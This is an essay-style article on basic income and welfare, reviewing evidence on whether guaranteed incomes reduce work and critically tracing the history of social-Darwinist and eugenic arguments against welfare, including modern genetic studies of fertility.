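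The idle rich are a harder case for the objector. Someone who inherits 2 million and invests it at 4 per cent gets 80,000 a year without working, and the money comes out of what other people produce. Elster's sentence is about living off others' labour, so it applies to the heir too, even though he owns his shares and the surfer depends on taxes. Anyone who believes it should want to tax heirs heavily or send them out to work. This doesn't show that the surfer should be paid, since both may be acting unfairly. But it suggests that he could be paid by taxing large inheritances and dividing the proceeds equally. He would then be living on money the heir didn't earn either.

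White later moved some way towards this view. In *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income* (2006) he weighed four replies to the objection. He found little merit in the one based on an ideal of how people should live, but thought the other three together made a powerful answer. These are that people have a claim to a share of inherited assets, that a basic income may do more for reciprocity than against it (for example by rewarding carers), and that the unfairness it allows may be smaller than the unfairness it removes. He added that there might still be other reasons of justice for attaching conditions.

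Officials also make mistakes when they test who deserves help. Suppose 1,000 people claim support, of whom 50 could work but won't, and officials judge each case correctly nine times out of ten. They will refuse 45 of the 50 shirkers, along with 95 of the 950 honest claimants. About two-thirds of the people they refuse should have been helped. This proportion rises when there are fewer shirkers, because officials refuse fewer of them but still misjudge a tenth of the honest claimants.

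This dispute is current in Britain, where the government has backed a review by the former minister Alan Milburn that proposes a youth allowance for young people who accept certain obligations. In a November 2026 article listed on the *Opinion* page of the Basic Income Earth Network, which promotes basic income, Lee Seng Kiat asks how much of the planned spending will go to administration rather than to young people. Noguera, in a reply to White's book, argues that separating income support from employment altogether is at present fairer and more efficient. But a negative income tax would also separate them, since its administrators don't have to judge how hard anyone has tried. Errors in testing effort are therefore a strong argument against work tests but a weaker one for paying everybody.

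### Would people stop working?

Some people oppose a basic income mainly because they expect so many recipients to stop working that too few people will be left to pay for it. This prediction is separate from the moral objection. If the moral objectors are right, paying even one surfer is unfair, though everybody else works as before. The payments would become unaffordable if half the population stopped working, whether or not they had a right to stop.

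The prediction holds only if recipients work much less and other people then respond by working less or refusing to pay, as conditional cooperators do when they meet free riders in a public-goods game. Experiments have mostly tested the effect on recipients' work.

Between 1968 and 1980 the American and Canadian governments ran five experiments in which low-income families received a guaranteed income, usually for three years. The payments worked as a negative income tax, shrinking as earnings rose. Widerquist's *The Negative Income Tax Experiments of the 1970s* summarises the older estimates, in which husbands worked 0.5 to 9 per cent less, and wives up to 27 per cent less, than their counterparts in comparison families. Many economists concluded that the effects were small, and that outside Seattle and Denver they were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

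The economists Chris and Craig Riddell re-examined the data in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?* (2025). The original analysts of the New Jersey experiment had left out about half the families, including couples who separated. In Manitoba the money ran out before anyone analysed the results, and much of the information stayed on paper in an archive. Riddell and Riddell digitised the missing records from Winnipeg, which brought the sample there to 821 couples. They excluded Seattle and Gary, Indiana, because the families offered the guarantee in each city differed from the comparison families before the payments began. In Seattle all the comparison families joined in December 1970, while half of those offered the guarantee joined between August and October 1971, after mass layoffs at Boeing.

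Riddell and Riddell found much larger reductions in work among two-parent families than the older studies had. The figures are averages for everyone offered the guarantee, whether or not they took it up.

| Fall in hours worked per year | Wives | Husbands |
|---|---|---|
| Manitoba | 144 (26%) | 123 (8%) |
| Denver | 101 (21%) | 173 (10%) |
| New Jersey | 86 (36%) | 35 (2%, possibly chance) |

The only earlier study of Manitoba had estimated that wives worked 15 fewer hours and husbands 17 fewer. A husband in Denver who worked 173 fewer hours a year gave up more than four weeks of full-time work. The percentage reductions for wives are large partly because few wives had jobs. In New Jersey only 15 per cent did, so a fairly small drop in hours was a large share of wives' total hours.

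The Manitoba records also contained answers about family life that nobody had analysed. Among comparison families, 85 per cent of wives and 80 per cent of husbands said they were happy, and the guarantee raised both figures by about 5 percentage points. It also raised the share who were happy with their marriage, by 12 points from 75 per cent for wives and by 7 points from 85 per cent for husbands. Wives became much more satisfied with their husbands' help around the house. Only about 500 wives and 500 husbands answered the questions on marriage, some two years into the experiment, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the results make it hard to describe the lost hours as mere idleness. They also undermine the finding that guaranteed incomes break up marriages, which had hurt the policy in Congress. The extra separations behind that finding occurred only in Seattle, where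 the comparison was unsound.

Single mothers responded differently. *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (Riddell and Riddell, 2021) found that in Manitoba, single mothers offered the guarantee worked about 210 hours a year (34 per cent) more than the comparison group. In Denver, mothers who had been on welfare worked about 35 per cent more, while those who already had jobs worked about 10 per cent less, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

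The likely reason is that ordinary welfare had discouraged work even more. Manitoba cut a mother's welfare by about a dollar for every dollar she earned, so earning 1,000 dollars left her little better off. Under a guarantee that shrank by 50 cents for each dollar, she would keep 500. A mother who already had a job and no welfare had two reasons to work less under the same guarantee, since it gave her extra money and she would lose part of it if she earned more.

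### Newer trials

The best recent evidence from a rich country is a trial by the research organisation OpenResearch, which gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, or about 70 hours a year, and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. The payments did not shrink as recipients earned more, so a high withdrawal rate can't explain why they worked less. Instead, some people choose to work a little less when they have more money.

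A German trial found no such fall in working hours. From 2021 to 2024, about 120 people aged 21 to 40, who lived alone on low or middle incomes, received 1,200 euros a month. They kept working about 40 hours a week, as the comparison group did, and were more satisfied with their lives. But with so few recipients, researchers would struggle to distinguish a fall of an hour a week from chance, so the German and American results don't conflict.

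Finland tested whether unemployed people would work more if they could keep their benefit. Prochazka describes how, from January 2017, Finland paid 2,000 of them 560 euros a month without requiring them to look for work, and let them keep the money if they found a job. In 2022 Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen reported that in the first year the recipients worked about as many days as other unemployed people. Stronger incentives to work don't always have the effect they had on Manitoba's single mothers.

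In poorer countries, people who receive cash tend to work more. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, reproduces the summary of a study that pooled 115 evaluations of 72 unconditional cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries. On average, the money increased labour supply, income, food consumption, school enrolment and children's height for their age. A poor farmer may have spare time but no money for seed, a cow or a sewing machine, and cash lets her put that time to use.

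The longest trial is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in some villages about 75 US cents a day for twelve years. Adults in other villages got the same payments for two years or a lump sum of about $500. In 2023 Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported results from about two years into the trial. Recipients had not reduced their total work, but many had moved from working for wages to working for themselves. Those promised twelve years of payments had started more businesses than those promised two.

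### What a trial can't show

A three-year trial can understate how much a permanent payment would reduce work, because someone who will lose the payment in 2024 has good reason not to give up a career in 2021. But a temporary payment can also exaggerate the effect, because studying or staying at home with a baby is easier to afford while the payment lasts. Philip Robins and Richard West estimated in 1980 that families in Seattle and Denver took 2.4 years to adjust fully to a guaranteed income. If that is typical, many trials end soon after their participants have adjusted.

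The participants are also too few to affect anyone else. If a million people turned down the worst jobs, employers would have to improve the pay or conditions, which might bring some of them back. Widerquist also notes that the 1970s experiments mostly enrolled people near the poverty line, who are most likely to respond to a guarantee. In one simulation, a national scheme in the United States reduced work by about a third as much as the Gary experiment had.

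A small trial cannot test whether idleness spreads. The best evidence is from Dauphin, a Manitoba town where every low-income family could claim a guaranteed income. David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated in 2017 that the share of people in work there fell by about 11 percentage points, and they attributed roughly 30 per cent of the fall to living in a community where everyone was eligible. Dauphin was not a randomised experiment, so other changes in the town may have contributed. Still, the estimate is evidence that a guarantee reduces work more when it covers a whole community than when it covers scattered families.

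Participants' taxes don't pay for basic income trials. Riddell and Riddell cite an estimate that a basic income large enough to meet basic needs in the United States would cost about twice as much as all existing transfers. The state would take some of that money back from the people it paid, but tax rates would still have to rise a lot. Nearly all the trials leave out high earners, who would pay more in tax than they received.

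Higher taxes could in principle start the spiral that opponents fear. Suppose a country needs 400 billion for its basic income and raises it with a 40 per cent tax on wages of 1,000 billion. If the payments then lead people to work 5 per cent less, the tax brings in only 380 billion, so the government raises the rate, and people work less again. If each extra point of tax reduces work by half of 1 per cent, each increase is smaller than the last and the rate settles just below 43 per cent. If each extra point reduces work by 2 per cent, the tax never brings in more than about 385 billion at any rate, and the scheme fails. Most estimates of how people respond to taxes are much closer to the first case. But a country that already has high taxes has less room to raise them if work falls more than expected.

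### Is working less a failure?

In *The Fatal Trap UBI Boosters Keep Falling Into*, Widerquist advises supporters to stop defending the policy by showing that recipients keep working. He argues that any payment large enough to live on lets people refuse a job, which benefits those in gruelling, badly paid work. He also warns against boasting when a trial increases work, as supporters did in Stockton, California. He says small payments usually lead people who work little to work more, while larger payments often lead full-time workers to work less, so supporters who praise the first result will have trouble explaining the second.

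Widerquist is right that hours of paid work are a poor measure of success. A mother who spends 144 more hours a year with her children, in a marriage she now likes better, has not wasted that time. If a worker can afford to spend an extra month looking for a job that suits her, her next employer may gain as well. But he also says that no participant in these experiments responds by leaving the labour force, and the OpenResearch trial found that some did. And when a recipient works less, other people still have to pay more tax or the payment has to shrink. A defender of basic income can argue that the recipient's free time is worth that cost, but should then say so to taxpayers.

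### Countries that have tried it

Payments to a whole population avoid some of the limits of trials. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that its dividend had not reduced the share of people in work, though it had raised the share in part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend is permanent, but it is usually only $1,000 to $2,000 a year.

Iran made larger payments. From the end of 2010 it cut subsidies for fuel and bread and used the savings to send nearly every household cash worth about 29 per cent of median household income. In a 2018 study, Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no evidence that the transfers reduced work overall, though some people in their twenties may have worked less. Inflation has since eroded most of the payment's value.

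Iran paid household heads, so its scheme does not meet BIEN's requirement that a basic income go to individuals. Taiwan's payments are universal but not regular. Prochazka (2026), in *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent*, reports that Taiwan sent every resident 6,000 Taiwan dollars in 2023 and 10,000 in 2025, and that a bill for another 10,000 reached a legislative committee in 2026.

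The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state of about 42,000 people, comes closest to a national basic income. Its quarterly payments, called Enra after a woven basket for sharing food, go to registered citizens from children to pensioners. Johnson (2025), in *Enrā week in RMI*, reports that the first payment, in November 2025, was $201.92. The payment fell to about $160 in March 2026 because the same amount of money was divided among 40,610 recipients, up from 33,119. The World Bank then added funds, and the Marshall Islands Journal's *Enra payment distributed* (2026) reports an August payment of $215.85 each to 40,714 people.

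Recipients must be citizens who live in the country. Johnson (2026) reports that people who stay abroad for more than 90 days lose the payment, unless they are students, diplomats or medical patients, and that officials used travel records to remove about 410 names in May. Most of the money, $6.6 million a quarter, comes from the American-backed trust fund, under a treaty between the two countries. The Lowy Institute describes a narrow tax base and heavy reliance on outside money, so Enra is a poor test of whether taxpayers would keep paying for one another.

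The Marshall Islands scheme also doesn't test what happens when people can live without working, because it pays only about $800 a year, a little over $2 a day, in a country that imports much of its food. The government hopes the money will persuade more people to stay, according to RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration*. *Beyond Cash*, a November 2026 article by Nematova and Ryu for the United Nations Development Programme, treats the scheme's effects on migration and employment as open questions.

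## The social-Darwinist argument against welfare

Philosophers who object to paying the surfer say that he treats taxpayers unfairly. An older objection to welfare concerns people who are not yet born. Those who raise it think that public relief keeps alive people whom competition would have removed, and that society gets worse as those people have children. In numbered steps, the argument runs:

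1. When people compete for a living, the unfit die early or raise few children.
2. The poor are, on the whole, less fit than other people.
3. Welfare lets the poor survive and raise more children than they otherwise would.
4. Later generations are then worse than they would have been.
5. Governments should not make later generations worse.
6. So governments should not provide welfare.

The first three premises are factual. The fourth is mostly factual too, and it implies that whatever makes people poor passes from parents to children. But "worse" also needs a standard, such as health or happiness, which can't be drawn from biology. The fifth premise is moral. "Fit" must mean something like strong or capable here, because in the biologist's sense anyone who raises many children is fit. Few writers held all five premises, and many of those remembered for the conclusion reached it by a different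 argument.

### Hunger before Darwin

From the reign of Elizabeth I, English parishes had to support their poor out of a local tax, the poor rate. The clergyman Joseph Townsend, who wanted charity to replace it, told a story in *A Dissertation on the Poor Laws* (1786) about the Pacific island of Juan Fernandez, where a Spanish sailor had left a pair of goats. The goats multiplied until food ran short and the weakest died. English privateers later used the island to stock up on provisions, so the Spaniards landed a pair of greyhounds to wipe the goats out. The dogs caught the careless goats, the rest kept to the crags, and only the strongest and most watchful dogs got enough to eat. Townsend concluded that food limits human numbers too. He argued that somebody must therefore go short, and asked whether it should be the industrious or the idle.

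Townsend's account of the goats and dogs resembles natural selection, which Darwin described 73 years later in *On the Origin of Species*, but Townsend did not say that either animal improved over the generations. He was interested in how the fear of hunger affects a living person, and thought that for the poor "it is only hunger which can spur and goad them on to labour". He even thought it useful that some of the poor were improvident, because otherwise nobody would do the dirtiest jobs or go to sea in wartime, so he had no reason to want improvident people to die out. Moorhouse's *A 'well-wisher' to man-kind* reports that his friend Jeremy Bentham dismissed the proposal as the "starvation principle". Townsend expected private kindness to do better than the poor rate, which in some parishes took half the value of the rents and, he believed, left farmers with little money or desire to give.

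The economist Thomas Malthus gave the best-known version of the argument about numbers in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He held that the poor laws defeat their own purpose because they encourage people to marry and have children without increasing the food supply. Suppose a parish grows enough food for 100 families and the promise of relief leads ten more couples to set up house. The same harvest now feeds 110 families, so each gets about 9 per cent less, and some families who were just managing have to ask for relief too. In the 1803 edition, Malthus proposed that the children of future marriages should have no right to parish support.

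Malthus worried about overpopulation, and he and Townsend held that relief increases the number of poor people. Neither held that it makes the human stock worse. Malthus thought selective breeding might improve humans to some extent, as it does animals, but he did not expect this to happen, because it would mean condemning "all the bad specimens to celibacy".

### Spencer

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who later coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", put together most of the steps of the social-Darwinist argument. But in *Social Statics* (1851) he began with rights. He held that the state exists to protect each person's freedom, as long as that freedom doesn't infringe the equal freedom of others. He thought a state that takes from one man to feed another breaks this rule, so he would have opposed the poor laws even if he had thought them biologically harmless.

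Spencer also considered an argument close to the one Van Parijs later made for basic income. He agreed in 1851 that everyone has an equal right to the use of the earth, and that landowners had robbed everyone else of their share. He denied that poor relief made up for this, because most of the people who paid for it owned no land, and only a few of the dispossessed received any of the money. A basic income funded by a land tax would avoid both objections, but not his further objection that compensation of any sort helped to postpone a just reform of land ownership. He called parish relief "hush-money".

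The biological case against welfare contains two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is about who survives. Predators keep a herd healthy by killing its sick and slow members, and Spencer thought poverty had a similar effect on society. He argued that relief stops this "purifying process" and makes matters worse by taxing careful people, who then find it harder to afford children. He applied this argument to sick labourers, widows and orphans, and admitted that it seemed harsh.

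The other argument, which Spencer thought more serious, is about how hardship changes those who live through it. He believed that children inherit at birth some of what their parents have acquired by effort, an idea usually associated with the French naturalist Lamarck. If a labourer learns to save because he has gone hungry, his children are born a little more prudent. Spencer thought that relief removes this pressure, so the family loses some of what its ancestors gained and a later generation has to suffer the same misery to get it back. The poor themselves improve in this process, so nobody needs to die. But the argument depends entirely on Lamarck's kind of inheritance, which biologists were already abandoning in Spencer's lifetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* describes his later view that, as human minds develop, the inherited effects of effort gradually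 replace natural selection as the main cause of change.

Spencer cared about later generations for the sake of their happiness. He thought that people badly suited to social life suffer most, so helping them to multiply tends "to fill the world with those to whom life will bring most pain". So his moral premise is that more happiness later can outweigh suffering now. This is a much more respectable view than the one the philosopher G. E. Moore attributed to him in 1903, when he accused Spencer of confusing what survives with what is good.

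Spencer wanted people to help the poor voluntarily. Liberty Matters' *Spencer on Poverty* (2014) examines the two passages that critics quote most, including the line about people too weak to live that "it is best they should die", and shows that he defended charity straight after each. He approved of helping the victims of accidents, fraud and bad luck, and even of giving a spendthrift a second chance once he had suffered enough to remember it. He thought civilisation depended on sympathy, that charity exercised it, and that the poor rate gave people an excuse not to use it. He imagined a decent man who tells a beggar to go to the parish and shuts the door. The essay defends Spencer but grants that his cold tone is partly to blame for his reputation.

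Allowing private charity creates a difficulty for the biological argument, because help from a neighbour keeps a man alive and able to have children just as well as help from the parish does. Spencer's answer was that private givers would mostly help the unlucky and pass over the idle. This may have been true in a village where people knew one another. But if so, the objection applies only to indiscriminate relief, and a public office that judged claimants well would avoid it. Only the argument from rights, and perhaps the one about sympathy, rules out state relief altogether.

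Spencer repeated his case in 1884 in *The Sins of Legislators*, an essay that Econlib republishes as part of his book *The Man versus the State*, this time by contrasting families with states. He argued that parents must give most to the child who can do least, because a species that fed its newborns according to merit would disappear in a generation. Among adults, each must get as much as its abilities bring in. Spencer thought that applying the family rule to adults or the adult rule to children would be fatal, and that a society that favoured its weaker members would lose out to its rivals. He also complained that the poor laws took money from washerwomen and sick mechanics to feed people who deserved it less, an objection about fairness that has nothing to do with heredity.

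His evidence also tends to be about incentives. In *The Coming Slavery*, from the same book, Spencer tells how his uncle, a clergyman near Bath, enforced the harsher Poor Law of 1834 in a parish of 800 people. Within two years the poor rate fell from £700 to £200 a year, and only 15 people had to enter the workhouse, although 100 had recently drawn relief at home. If the story is accurate, many of the 100 could find work when they had to, which if anything counts against the idea that the poor were unfit. Two years is also too short for changes in breeding to have had any effect.

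### Darwin's worry and his refusal

In *The Descent of Man* (1871; second edition at Classics in the History of Psychology), Darwin wrote that civilised people build asylums, pass poor laws and vaccinate those who would once have died of smallpox, so that "the weak members of civilised societies propagate their kind". He thought anyone who had bred farm animals would know that this must be highly injurious to the human race.

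He quoted the essayist William Rathbone Greg, who complained that the careless Irishman "multiplies like rabbits" while the prudent Scot marries late and leaves few children. Greg claimed that in a country that began with a thousand Saxons and a thousand Celts, five-sixths of the people would be Celts after a dozen generations. The Celts would reach that share by raising only about 14 per cent more children than the Saxons in each generation. But Greg's argument depends on the assumption that Celts are born reckless and Saxons are born careful, for which he offered little but prejudice.

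Darwin took Greg's fear seriously, but he listed checks on the process. Poor families crowded into towns, where far more infants died. At thirty, a heavy drinker could expect to live another 13.8 years, against 40.59 for a rural labourer. Darwin also noted that the rich interfere with selection. Armies take the strongest young men and leave weaker men at home to marry, and under primogeniture an eldest son inherits the estate and marries however feeble he is. Anyone who opposes poor relief on these grounds should presumably also object to conscription and landed estates.

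Darwin accepted that caring for the weak makes later generations worse, but he denied that this settled what to do. He argued that people help the helpless out of sympathy, which evolved as one of the social instincts, and that they could not suppress it "without deterioration in the noblest part of our nature". Neglecting the weak, he wrote, would bring only a "contingent benefit, with an overwhelming present evil". He hoped, without much confidence, that the weak might choose not to marry. He also thought that in highly civilised nations education, good laws and public opinion did more for progress than natural selection. Yet near the end of the book he wrote that "there should be open competition for all men", and that laws and customs should not stop the ablest from raising the most children.

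### Galton and the opposite policy

Darwin's cousin Francis Galton shared the worry about breeding but drew a different lesson from it. He wanted people to take over from nature the job of improving human stock, and to do it "providently, quickly, and kindly". He coined the word "eugenics" for this in 1883. In an 1865 article he imagined a state that held examinations to find the most gifted young men and women, gave each couple £5,000 as a wedding present, and paid to bring up their children, so that support went to the talented rather than the needy.

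Later eugenicists were more interested in preventing births. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and many other American states followed. The English socialist Sidney Webb wrote in 1910 that no consistent eugenist could believe in laissez-faire, because he "must interfere, interfere, interfere!" Between 1935 and 1975 Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people, many of them under pressure, while its governments were building one of the most generous welfare states in the world.

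Galton's followers and Spencer's agreed on most of the factual premises but wanted opposite things from the state. Their disagreement shows that the numbered argument is missing a premise. Even if welfare did make later generations worse, a government could keep it and control who has children, as Sweden did. To conclude that welfare should go, the argument must also assume that the state may not or cannot control births. Spencer could supply this premise, because his law of equal freedom forbids controlling births too. An opponent of welfare who rejects state sterilisation as a violation of rights is making a moral claim that has nothing to do with heredity, and has to explain why the poor have a right to have children but no right to food.

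### Sumner's forgotten man

William Graham Sumner, a sociologist at Yale, is the American historians most often group with Spencer. In *What Social Classes Owe to Each Other* (1883), he described how A and B decide together what C must do for D. The reformers think about D, the poor man, but nobody thinks about C, the Forgotten Man, who supports himself and also pays for the help D receives. Sumner did sometimes appeal to nature, as when he said that "a drunkard in the gutter is just where he ought to be", and he defended millionaires as the product of natural selection. But the Forgotten Man's complaint is that others are spending his money, and that complaint doesn't depend on whether the poor pass on inferior traits to their children.

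Sumner did not reliably side with the rich either. Leonard (2009), in *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism*, notes that Sumner opposed the tariffs that American industry profited from, and that in 1909 he accused the Republican Party of conspiring to hold power for the benefit of the wealthy. Darwin's name appears only a few times in *Folkways* (1906), Sumner's most important treatise.

### Hardin, Dawkins and the commons

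Townsend had compared poor relief to a common pasture, on which unlimited grazing starves everybody's cattle. The American ecologist Garrett Hardin made the same comparison famous in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). Suppose ten herdsmen share a field, and an extra cow brings its owner 1 unit but does 2 units of damage to the grazing. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, 0.2, so he gains 0.8 and adds the cow, though the group loses 1. Hardin thought parents in a welfare state are in the herdsman's position, because others pay part of the cost of each extra child. If the children of improvident parents starved, he wrote, the public would have no interest in controlling how many children people had.

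Hardin argued that appeals to conscience would not help, because they select against people who have a conscience. Suppose half of all couples respond to an appeal and have two children, the other half ignore it and have three, and children behave as their parents did. After five generations, the responsive families would make up 12 per cent of the population. Hardin said it made no difference whether the attitude was passed on through genes or upbringing.

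In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), Garrett Hardin proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning that people should vote to limit their own freedom to have children. Like Malthus, he feared population growth more than inferior stock, but he shared the eugenicists' wish for the state to control births. He did not call for an end to welfare in that article, but "Lifeboat Ethics: The Case Against Helping the Poor" (1974) opposed food aid to countries whose populations were growing fast.

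The biologist Richard Dawkins made a milder version of the point in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). In nature, parents who have more children than they can feed lose some of them, so genes for having too many do not spread. A welfare state removes that penalty. Dawkins called it "perhaps the greatest altruistic system the animal kingdom has ever known", and said that any such system is unstable because selfish individuals can abuse it. But he also said that most people rightly want a welfare state, and concluded that it must be combined with contraception. Critics sometimes wrongly quote the remark about abuse as an attack on welfare.

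The modern work closest to the full argument is probably *The Bell Curve* (1994), in which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray urged the United States to end cash and services for poor women who have babies. They argued that this support subsidised births among women who tended to score low on intelligence tests, and that this would lower the country's average ability.

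### Who were the social Darwinists?

The historian Richard Hofstadter's *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944) popularized the phrase "social Darwinism." Hofstadter wrote that businessmen and conservatives in late nineteenth-century America had seized on "the survival of the fittest" to defend unregulated competition. He presented Spencer and Sumner as their philosophers, and the sociologist Lester Ward and other reformers as the people who defeated them.

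Later historians have rejected much of this portrait. In *The Survival of the Fittest is our Doctrine*, Bannister (1970) found that the reformers whose complaints Hofstadter and others had used as evidence seldom named anybody who held the doctrine. One of the earliest of these reformers, the economist and protectionist Henry Carey, added an attack on Darwin to a book of 1872 just before it went to press. Carey objected to Darwin's passage about vaccination but ignored his conclusion that people must go on helping the weak. The philosopher Francis Bowen and the land reformer Henry George made similar charges in 1879. All three already disliked Malthus, and Bannister thinks they treated Darwinism as another version of Malthus's ideas. He also cites the historian Irving Wyllie, who found little sign that businessmen used Darwin's catchwords to defend themselves. According to Leonard, they were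 much more likely to appeal to religion, the common good or stories of poor boys who made their fortunes.

Leonard also traces the phrase "social Darwinism" through JSTOR, a database of academic journals. It appears in 11 articles and reviews from before 1916, 49 from 1916 to 1943, and 4,258 from 1944 to 2007. The number of journals grew greatly over that time, but the phrase's share of items also rose, from about one in 18,500 before 1916 to one in 580 after Hofstadter's book. Before 1944 writers rarely applied the phrase to Spencer, and normally used it for people who defended war on biological grounds. Spencer despised such people, and mocked Englishmen who couldn't bear to see hardship at home but were content to see whole peoples exterminated abroad. Ward, the hero of Hofstadter's story, wrote in 1907 that it was "wholly inappropriate" to call laissez-faire economics social Darwinism,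 though he thought the economics was wrong.

These historians make a good case that the label began as an accusation and that few Americans fitted it. But Leonard goes too far in defending Spencer when he approvingly quotes Howard Kaye's statement that Spencer and Sumner did not advocate applying natural selection to society. In the 1884 essay on Econlib, Spencer wrote that Darwin's discovery had strengthened the position he took in 1851, and that the benefits of the survival of the fittest were "immeasurably greater" than he had then realised. He complained that people were now doing all they could "to further survival of the unfittest". He preferred his own theory of inheritance and left room for charity, but he did use natural selection to argue against public relief.

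The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, who admired Spencer, wrote in 1889 that competition "is best for the race, because it insures the survival of the fittest". In the same essay he recommended heavy estate taxes on the rich.

Hofstadter described a "Darwinist collectivism" among reformers who favoured eugenics or empire, and concluded that Darwinism was "a neutral instrument, capable of supporting opposite ideologies". Leonard thinks that readers took up Hofstadter's attack on free markets and mostly forgot this part of the book, which would explain why people still call Spencer a social Darwinist but hardly ever use the name for the progressives who wanted the state to decide who should have children.

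## Whether the social-Darwinist premises hold

If "fit" has its biological meaning, the first premise of the argument against welfare is true by definition. The second premise then depends on whether poor people have fewer children than rich people, and the answer has changed more than once.

### Who leaves more descendants?

Abdellaoui, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, describe about 15,000 wills that Englishmen left between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries. The wealthiest men had nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest, probably because fewer of their children died and because women tended to prefer richer husbands. Around the Industrial Revolution, richer people across much of the world began to have fewer children than poorer people.

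In Sweden the link between income and fertility seems to have reversed again. The demographer Martin Kolk used tax registers to add up the lifetime incomes of people born there in 1940, 1950, 1960 and 1970, according to Stockholm University's *Swedes with high incomes have more children* (2022). In N-IUSSP's *Income and fertility*, Kolk reports that men with higher lifetime incomes had more children in all four groups. Among women, the link was negative in the oldest group and positive in the youngest. The pattern is partly due to his counting parental benefits as income, but it also appears, more weakly, in earnings alone.

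If fitness means reproductive success, a poor English family was less fit than a rich one in 1650 and probably fitter in 1900, while a poor Swedish man is less fit than a rich one today. Talent can't have shifted between rich and poor that often, so reproductive success is no guide to merit.

If "fit" means capable instead, the argument predicts that a generous welfare state will let the least capable people have the most children. *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967* tested a similar claim using the intelligence tests that Swedish men took for military service. When it compared brothers, the lowest-scoring men had 0.56 fewer children than men with average scores, and the highest-scoring had 0.09 more. Abdellaoui and his colleagues report that in Britain, people with rare genetic variants that seriously impair intelligence also have fewer children, especially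 if they are men. The welfare state hasn't stopped selection against low intelligence.

### What children inherit

The argument also depends on the causes of poverty being inherited genetically. Parents also pass on money, neighbours and habits. If a girl does badly at school because her family is poor, a payment to the family may help her and later her own children. Geneticists try to separate genetic effects from these other influences with polygenic scores, which add up thousands of a person's genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait such as years of schooling.

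The best genetic scores for schooling account for 12 to 16 per cent of the differences among Europeans. According to Abdellaoui and colleagues, about half of that comes from the clustering of money in families and from people marrying others like themselves. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* examined 1,095 families with scores for both parents and a child. Children whose score was one standard deviation higher did 0.34 of a standard deviation better at school at 16. Once the researchers allowed for the parents' scores, the difference fell to 0.22. One likely reason is that parents with high scores tend to provide a better start in life, whichever of their genes the child inherits.

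A genetic score can reflect the effects of poverty. In Britain the score for schooling accounts for 1 per cent of the differences in height between individuals but 64 per cent of the differences between regions. The score for height accounts for 52 per cent of the regional differences. Abdellaoui's team thinks the schooling score accounts for more because it is higher in prosperous regions, where children grow taller.

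How much genes matter also depends on the society. Twin studies attribute 5 per cent of the differences in schooling among European women born between 1900 and 1909 to genes, and 58 per cent among those born in the 1980s. Women's access to schools changed in that time far more than their genes did. Equalising opportunity can therefore increase the share of the remaining differences that comes from genes, which is awkward for defenders of the welfare state. This doesn't always happen, though. In American data, *The Bell Curve Revisited* found that a genetic score for schooling one standard deviation higher went with about half a year more schooling, and that the link was no stronger for people born later.

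### Do cash payments change births?

The third premise concerns both survival and births. The part about survival is true where many poor children die. Edward Miguel and colleagues reported in 2025 that one-time payments of about $1,000 to poor households in rural Kenya cut infant deaths by nearly half. In rich countries few infants die, so the premise depends almost entirely on births.

Economic theory gives some support to the claim that welfare increases births. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) explain that a higher wage makes children easier to afford but also increases the earnings a parent loses by taking time off work to raise them. If raising a child takes 1,000 hours of potential working time, a parent earning 10 an hour gives up 10,000 and a parent earning 30 gives up 30,000. A basic income makes children easier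 to afford without raising anyone's wage, so in their model it should lead to more births.

In practice, benefits seem to have little effect on births. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui cite reviews that found only weak evidence of an effect. In the 1990s many American states adopted a "family cap", which denied mothers on welfare any extra money for a new baby. Melissa Kearney found in 2004 that the cap had not reduced births. From 2017 Britain refused most low-income families additional benefit for a third or later child. Mary Reader, Jonathan Portes and Ruth Patrick found in 2022 that births had fallen only slightly.

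However, Sarah Cowan and Kiara Douds reported in 2022 that Alaska's dividend had raised births in the short term, particularly among disadvantaged women. Some of those women may have had children earlier rather than had more children. Still, the third premise is probably true to a small extent, but the argument depends on a large effect.

### How fast is the population changing?

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui compared 33 polygenic scores with family size in 409,629 British people. Scores that correlated with higher earnings, more schooling and better health also correlated with fewer children. This is the pattern social Darwinists feared. It was strongest among people with low incomes and little education, but it was reversed among women who had their first child at 22 or later.

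Several average scores shifted by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation over thirty years of births. If one standard deviation of the schooling score corresponds to half a year of schooling, as in the American data, a shift of that size corresponds to about five school days. The participants were volunteers, and correcting for this made the effects about 50 per cent larger. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui conclude that it is probably too early to tell whether this selection matters for the population's average traits.

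Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, used Icelandic family records, which are nearly complete for people born after 1910. Women whose genetic score for schooling was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer. The link between score and number of children disappears if children whose mothers were 21 or younger, or whose fathers were 22 or younger, are left out. The average score fell by about 0.01 of a standard deviation per decade, which corresponds to about 13 school days per century on the Icelandic figures.

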